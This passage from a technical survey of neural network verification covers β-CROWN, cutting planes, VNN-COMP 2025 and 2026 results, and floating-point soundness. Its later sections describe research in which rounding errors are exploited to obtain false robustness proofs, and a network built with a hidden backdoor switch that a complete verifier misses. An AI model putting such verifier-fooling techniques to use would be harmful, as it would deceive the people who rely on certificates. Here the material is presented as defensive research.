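where the last term could come from a ReLU that is always active. The smallest margin is 0.2, at x = 0. Here the unstable ReLU raises the margin, so CROWN needs a line below it. Any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do, and it gives

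m ≥ 0.2 + (α − ½)x ≥ 0.2 − |α − ½|.

A slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of −0.3, which proves nothing, while a slope of ½ gives the exact bound of 0.2. α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient ascent. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after a few steps without risking a false proof.

### Making the bounds respect a split

Fast bounds are of limited use in branch and bound if they ignore the splits. Suppose the verifier leaves α at 0 in the last example and splits the ReLU instead. If the ReLU is active, the margin is 0.2 + x/2 and x must be at least 0. CROWN uses the new formula but still minimises it over the whole interval from −1 to 1. The minimum is at x = −1, which the split has excluded, so CROWN returns −0.3 again. The inactive case fails in the same way at x = 1, so the verifier has made no progress even though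 no unstable ReLUs remain.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem by adding a term for each split, with a multiplier β that may not be negative:

| Case | Bound without β | Function with β | Bound at β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| active, x ≥ 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 + x/2 − βx | 0.2 |
| inactive, x ≤ 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 − x/2 + βx | 0.2 |

The extra term is never positive at points that satisfy the split, so it can't raise the function there, and a lower bound on the new function is also a lower bound on the margin. The term is positive at points that violate the split, which stops them from determining the minimum. β-CROWN adjusts all the multipliers together with the slopes, again by gradient ascent.

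The multipliers also help when a branch's splits contradict one another, so that the branch contains no inputs. With plain CROWN, the search often doesn't detect the contradiction and keeps splitting. In β-CROWN, larger multipliers can push the empty branch's bound above zero, so the search discards it.

With the best multipliers, β-CROWN matches the bound of a linear program that includes the splits. It can give a tighter bound because it also re-optimises the bounds l and u of the hidden ReLUs, which LP-based verifiers usually keep fixed during the search. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound ran up to three orders of magnitude faster with β-CROWN than with linear programs on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems. When they stopped the search early to use it as an incomplete verifier, it proved more images robust than a method based on semidefinite programming, in about a thousandth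 of the time.

### Cutting planes and the remaining role of mixed-integer solvers

The GPU verifiers still timed out on some problems that a general mixed-integer solver could finish quickly, sometimes without branching. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traced the solver's advantage to cutting planes. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that excludes some solutions of the relaxation but none that a real input can produce.

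One example is the constraint r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2, which let a single linear program prove the toy network robust at ε = 1. Like a split, a cut can enter the bound through a multiplier:

m ≥ 2.5 − (r₁ + r₂) + β(r₁ + r₂ − 2).

At β = 1, the ReLU outputs cancel, leaving m ≥ 0.5, which proves robustness without any splits. GCP-CROWN (Zhang et al.) does this for any number of cuts. A cut can combine ReLUs from different layers and include the relaxed binary variables, which earlier bound propagation methods eliminated.

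GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which runs on the CPU with its own branching switched off while the GPU does the branching. Zhang and colleagues used this method to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, in less than five seconds each on average. On the harder oval21, they verified twice as many problems as the winner of the 2021 competition.

A later method, BICCOS, derives its cuts from the search. Suppose the search has ruled out any counterexample for the toy network with ReLU 1 active and ReLU 2 inactive. Any counterexample must then satisfy a₁ ≤ a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the binary variables of the two ReLUs, and this constraint can tighten the bounds of other branches. Planet's clauses record the same kind of information in the form of logical statements. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition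 (VNN-COMP 2024)* that BICCOS can scale to larger networks because it does not depend on an external mixed-integer solver.

The tool α,β-CROWN combines all of these methods. For smaller networks, it uses the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, and α-CROWN computes the bounds l and u before Gurobi starts its search. This replaces what can be the slowest step and keeps the search exact. Other tools also combine the methods. For example, Bright, a newer verifier from the University of Kent, lets users send selected branches to a mixed-integer solver.

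### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN won both of the latest competitions. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NeuralSAT combines bounds on the network with the conflict-driven search of SMT solvers, so the approach behind Reluplex and Planet survives there. The main addition to α,β-CROWN that year was Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away parts of a branch that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on the rest.

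In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of 3,373 instances, as Ladner and colleagues report. A new tool, Vibecheck, decided 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Like α,β-CROWN, it uses a GPU for branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, decided 1,551 instances, slightly less than half, without branching. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them decides the instance.

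Three of the benchmarks use adversarially trained networks. In the table, "proved" means the tool showed that the property holds, and "refuted" means it found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 1,080 | 418 proved, 662 refuted | 418 proved, 662 refuted | 161 proved, 662 refuted |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 66 proved | 64 proved | 8 proved |
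| ViT (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 123 proved | 111 proved | none |

The safeNLP benchmark has two small networks, each with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs, that classify sentences after a language model has turned them into lists of numbers. Each perturbation set is a box around reworded versions of one sentence. The best tools decided every instance within the 20-second limit, so the exact share of robust boxes is known to be 38.7%. PGD found all 662 counterexamples, so its estimate of that share was exact. Proofs were harder to obtain, and the simple tool failed to verify 257 of the 418 robust boxes. An attack can evidently be reliable on an adversarially trained network of this size, although 30 inputs give it a far smaller space to search than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

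The YOLO network is a much smaller version of a well-known object detector, trained adversarially and with an L1 penalty. An instance counts as proved if at least one predicted box still identifies the right object after any permitted change. No tool found a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN left six instances unresolved.

The ViT benchmark consists of two small vision transformers, which are not built from ReLUs alone. Both were trained mainly with PGD, and one also had a small weight on an interval loss. The benchmark excludes nearly all the images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded, along with those that a method like CROWN could prove easily. The 123 proofs therefore show that branching helps on images of intermediate difficulty, but they cannot be used to calculate verified accuracy on the test set.

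The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these images, which would make it much stronger than the overall winner. There is reason to doubt this result, because ACT was penalised for ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and this benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou's competition version could give false proofs on the same benchmark.

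The competition also includes much larger residual networks, with up to 3.8 million parameters, for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 100 and 200 classes). α,β-CROWN decided 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and 177 of the 200 TinyImageNet instances. But the developers trained these networks using CROWN's bounds, so the results provide little evidence about adversarial training on its own.

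### Which intervals have closed

Melis and colleagues directly compare PGD-trained teachers to students trained with an added certified loss, using a modern seven-layer convolutional architecture. α,β-CROWN proved none of ten images robust on the teachers. The table gives the upper bound from AutoAttack for each teacher and the full interval for each student. The last column applies the formula for missed vulnerable images to AutoAttack.

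| Data, ε | Teacher, upper bound | Student, exact robust accuracy | Student's vulnerable images AutoAttack missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.53–98.55% | at most 3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 93.98–94.64% | at most 14% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 65.08–68.39% | at most 23% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 35.84–36.69% | at most 5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 28.19–31.14% | at most 25% |

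For the student on MNIST at ε = 0.1, the two bounds differ by only about two of the 10,000 test images. At ε = 0.3, AutoAttack missed at most 14% of the student's vulnerable images, whereas 40-step PGD missed at least 66% of the vulnerable images for the regularised network of Xiao and colleagues. Both the attack and the training differ, so the lower miss rate could come from either.

None of the teachers' intervals has a useful lower bound. The comparison is conclusive only on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where the student's verified accuracy is higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack, so the student is more robust by at least 0.15 points. In the other four rows, the teacher could be more robust than the student or much less robust.

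Liu and colleagues also trained a larger MNIST network by PGD alone, and α,β-CROWN proved 87.8% of images robust on it at ε = 0.1. Ten images per teacher is a small sample, but sampling cannot explain the contrast. If the teacher for that radius were equally easy to verify, the chance of failing on all ten images would be less than one in a hundred million. The difference is likely due to Liu and colleagues training at ε = 0.3, three times the test radius, though the differing architectures may also contribute.

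Mixing in a certified loss does not close every interval. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen contributed six networks trained with MTL-IBP, the weighted average of an adversarial and a certified loss. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had run on all 10,000 test images for each network, with 1,000 seconds per image. If the timeouts are the only undecided cases, exact robust accuracy lies in these ranges:

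| Data, ε | Standard width | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04–72.62% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49–36.83% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81–30.17% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wider network's verified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it may well be the more robust of the two, because the verifier timed out on 14% of its images. De Palma and colleagues found that the certified loss needs far less weight at this radius than at 8/255. If Kaulen's networks follow the same pattern, the networks with the widest intervals are those whose training was closest to purely adversarial.

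The competition took 60 instances from these six networks, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out before. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck decided 33. For networks like these, more computing time still lets verifiers decide some instances, but the hardest images remain undecided.

The largest adversarially trained network with an exact figure in any of these studies is the 2018 MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues, which has 48,064 ReLUs. Its exact robust accuracy is 95.60% on the first 1,000 test images at ε = 0.1, and its training included all four of their additions. The largest network with an L1 penalty as the only addition is the 400-ReLU network of Tjeng and colleagues, at 90.26% on the full test set. The largest networks trained with PGD and no such additions on which a verifier settled every query are the two in safeNLP, with 128 ReLUs each.

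## Whether an exact answer holds on a real computer

The proofs behind these figures apply to networks that compute with real numbers. In practice, both the solver and the network round nearly every result to a fixed number of digits. Gurobi works in double precision (about 16 decimal digits), while networks usually run in single precision (about seven). Gurobi also accepts constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶ by default. A solver can therefore "prove" a property that the network doesn't have when it runs on a computer.

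### A margin that changes sign

Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits. The score of the correct label is the sum of 1 and four terms of 0.0004, and the highest wrong score is 1.001. The sign of the margin depends on the order of the additions:

| Calculation | Correct score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 1.0016 | 0.0006 |
| starting with the 1 | 1.000 | −0.001 |
| starting with the small terms | 1.002 | 0.001 |

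In the second row, each addition gives 1.0004, which the computer rounds back to 1.000, so all four small terms disappear. Single precision causes the same rounding at around the seventh digit. The order of additions depends on the software library and the processor, so two machines can give the same image different labels.

Rounding can change the label only if the margin is about as small as the rounding error. An adversary can search for an input with a margin that small, or build a network that makes the rounding error very large.

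### Adversarial examples for images with a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such inputs on ordinary networks. They used the 4,804-ReLU architecture of Xiao and colleagues for MNIST and its counterpart for CIFAR-10, both trained with PGD and the stability loss. MIPVerify proved 94.63% of the MNIST images robust at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. From each dataset, they picked 32 of these images at random and attacked them in three steps:

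1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Reducing the brightness by a further 10⁻⁷ of its original level, or less, made the proof fail.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted input with almost the smallest margin, by asking whether the margin could fall below a threshold and adjusting the threshold by binary search.
3. They added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that input and kept those that lowered the margin on the real network.

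The last step works because the rounding error jumps unpredictably when the input changes slightly. Jia and Rinard confirmed on one image that these jumps were not caused by ReLUs switching.

They ran the attack against five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The table shows how many of the 32 images in each dataset led to an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out:

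| Convolution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, was the most vulnerable. In 18 cases, the input from the second step was already misclassified and needed no random changes. Many attacks failed because the solver timed out, so 82 is a poor estimate of how many false proofs an attacker could find with more solver time.

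These false proofs are all for images that Jia and Rinard had darkened, tuning the brightness to the limit of what MIPVerify could prove. The experiment shows that a complete verifier's proof can be false, but it does not show that any proof for an unaltered test image was false.

The incomplete verifier CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are too loose to prove robustness when the true margin is almost zero, which protects it from small rounding errors but not from an adversary who also chooses the weights. CROWN merges layers whose ReLUs are always active, so it rounds differently from the network itself. Jia and Rinard used this difference to build a network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

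### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, made the rounding error decide the whole result. One ReLU in their network has two large weights that cancel, so at its highest it computes ω − ω + 1. With ω = 10¹⁷, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 16 apart, and the order again matters:

- (ω − ω) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1;
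- (ω + 1) − ω = ω − ω = 0.

The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. The solver rearranges the equations in ways the user cannot easily control, and in these tests it rounded away the 1. Without the 1, the ReLU never switches on in the solver's calculation, and every input gets the same label. Zombori and colleagues tried 500 random values of another weight with 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. MIPVerify missed the adversarial examples every time, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

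A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, so it was also spread over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers and ω = 2⁵⁴, the average weight is only about 6.5. All three solvers still missed the adversarial examples in more than 92% of these networks, and in every network when ω was larger.

They then used this ReLU as a hidden switch in the certifiably trained MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues had verified at ε = 0.1. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the modified network changes its answer to the next digit. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the network behaves normally on the test set, but an adversary may raise the pixel's value to 0.1. The true robust accuracy is therefore zero, but MIPVerify reported 95.62%, the same as for the original network.

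Verifying at a slightly larger ε than necessary would not help, because the solver misses the switch at every radius. Zombori and colleagues suggest adding tiny random noise to the weights so that the two large weights no longer cancel. This turns the switch off permanently about half the time. In the other cases the verifier can usually detect it, and with relative noise of 10⁻⁹ it found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. The defence works against this trick, but they expect that other tricks exist.

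A verifier that calculates exactly can still issue false certificates if the network itself rounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows this by using a similar cancellation against a different kind of verifier, which uses exact arithmetic to bound how fast the scores can change with the input. Murray added 10⁶ to every ReLU in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but its rounding errors grew about a million times. The verifier certified 9,549 test images, and a PGD search found an adversarial example for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

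### The effect on ordinary robust-accuracy figures

Without the added constants, Murray's search found no adversarial example for any certified test image at the usual radii. Counterexamples existed for other inputs, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about complete verifiers, because Murray's verifier is conservative, which leaves room for rounding errors, whereas a complete verifier can certify an image with almost no margin. The networks were also not adversarially trained.

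Zombori and colleagues tested this more directly by adding relative noise of 10⁻⁶ to the weights of the original MNIST network, about 17 times the largest relative error of a single rounding in single precision. MIPVerify's answer did not change for any of the 10,000 test images. With noise of 10⁻³, the exact robust accuracy changed by 0.01 percentage points. That network was certifiably trained, but it has the same architecture as the adversarially trained ones.

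A rough calculation also suggests that the effect is small. Jia and Rinard's random changes overcame margins of at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the smallest margins of the test images were spread evenly over a range of 10, about 0.3 images in 10,000 would have a margin between zero and that value. The real distribution is unknown, but rounding would have to affect 100 of the 10,000 images to change robust accuracy by one percentage point. By comparison, the gap between PGD and exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 was more than ten points, and solver timeouts often leave several points undecided. Rounding should matter just as little for minimum distortions, since Carlini and colleagues measured them only to a precision of 0.001.

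Rounding is therefore unlikely to matter for the published figures on ordinary adversarially trained networks. Pruned networks, such as those of Xiao and colleagues, call for more caution because Jia and Rinard cite a case in which MIPVerify returned "not a number" on pruned networks, a sign of serious numerical trouble. For a network from an untrusted source, a verified accuracy from these tools means little without further checks, because the true figure could be zero.

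Programming errors may be a bigger risk than rounding. They are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most test problems, so a false proof can be counted as a success. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) addresses this with SoundnessBench, a set of test problems. In 206 of them, it plants counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find, so any tool that reports a proof on one of these is wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, and Kaulen and colleagues list it among the benchmarks of the 2025 competition.

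### Checking counterexamples in the competition

An input is a valid counterexample if it lies in the perturbation set and the deployed network misclassifies it, even if the solver made rounding errors while finding it. Running the network can't check a robustness proof in the same way, because the proof covers infinitely many inputs. Undetected rounding errors therefore mainly affect verified accuracy, the lower bound on exact robust accuracy.

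Even checking counterexamples is difficult when the margin is almost zero. Earlier editions of the verification competition allowed for rounding by accepting small violations of the constraints. But a tolerance changes the problem, as the toy network of the first section shows. At ε = 1.24998, its smallest margin is 0.00004, so no counterexample exists and the query is unsatisfiable. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the query becomes satisfiable in two ways:

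- If the margin may be as high as 0.0001, the point (1.24998, 0) counts as a counterexample.
- If the input may exceed its limit by 0.0001, the point (1.25008, 0) counts, with a margin of −0.00016.

One tool could then prove the network robust while another returned a counterexample, and both would be right under the rules.

Ladner and colleagues describe how the 2026 competition changed this. The organisers check each input against the original limits with no tolerance and run the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running trained networks. A counterexample is fully correct only if the output also violates the property exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the organisers class the result separately. The tool still gets its 10 points, but the organisers cannot use the result to penalise another tool that reported a proof.

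Under these rules, (1.25008, 0) is invalid because it lies outside the perturbation set, whereas (1.24998, 0) falls into the separate class. A tool that returns (1.24998, 0) gets full points even though the network is robust, because the rules avoid punishing tools for harmless rounding. A wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn, but a false proof incurs this penalty only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers also acknowledge that results very close to the boundary could change with another version of the software.

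### Proofs that another program can check

A solver can make its proofs checkable by recording why each branch of the search contains no counterexample. For the toy network at ε = 1, any counterexample needs s ≥ 2.5, where s is the sum of the two ReLU outputs. Three branches cover every case:

| Branch | Facts used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU 1 inactive | r₁ = 0 and r₂ ≤ 2 | s ≤ 2 |
| ReLU 1 active, ReLU 2 inactive | r₁ ≤ 2 and r₂ = 0 | s ≤ 2 |
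| both active | s = 2x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1 | s ≤ 2 |

Each row contradicts s ≥ 2.5. In the last row, the solver only has to record the multiplier 2 for x₁ ≤ 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker only multiplies, adds and confirms that the branches cover every case, so it can be much simpler than the solver. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* shows that a branch with d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers.

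*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou and tested them on 180 queries about the aircraft networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's proof checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) replaces it with a checker whose correctness has a machine-checked proof. *TorchLean* (2026) similarly treats outside solvers as untrusted and checks their bounds and certificates in the proof assistant Lean.

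*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a modern satisfiability solver and writes the proofs in a standard format. An independent program, Carcara, checks them using arithmetic with as many digits as it needs. PICID shortens the proofs by dropping intermediate steps that the final contradiction does not use. This method comes from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), where it made proofs about ten times smaller.

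More than 99% of PICID's proofs were valid. Carcara rejected two outright. In another case, PICID reported that no counterexample existed, although Marabou had found one. The proof for that case had marked gaps at the steps where the error could have occurred.

On the two adversarially trained safeNLP networks, which have 128 ReLUs each, PICID verified 263 of the 418 robust boxes. Carcara confirmed the proofs for 216 of them, so about half of the robust boxes have an independently checked proof. PICID settled another 46 during preprocessing, which its proofs do not cover. PICID had up to 30 minutes for each query, whereas α,β-CROWN decided every query within 20 seconds. PICID is slower partly because it omits the leading tools' fast bounding methods, whose results are harder to turn into detailed proofs.

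### Proofs about the deployed network

A checked proof removes the solver's rounding errors but still applies to a network that computes with real numbers. To cover the deployed network, a verifier must also bound how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the perturbation set, then prove that the margin stays above that bound. Murray does this for the method based on score changes. Accounting for rounding lowered the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the method proves robust from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST, and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding errors with a double-precision run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. Most of the drop probably comes from loose bounds, since Murray's search at the usual radii found no false certificates for the test images on these networks.

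*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) verifies the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. Its benchmark has networks with up to 170,000 parameters, but according to Murray, existing program verifiers solve few of the benchmark's problems. Among verifiers that account for the network's rounding, FMIPVerify is the most closely related to MIPVerify. Murray says it has been tested only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.
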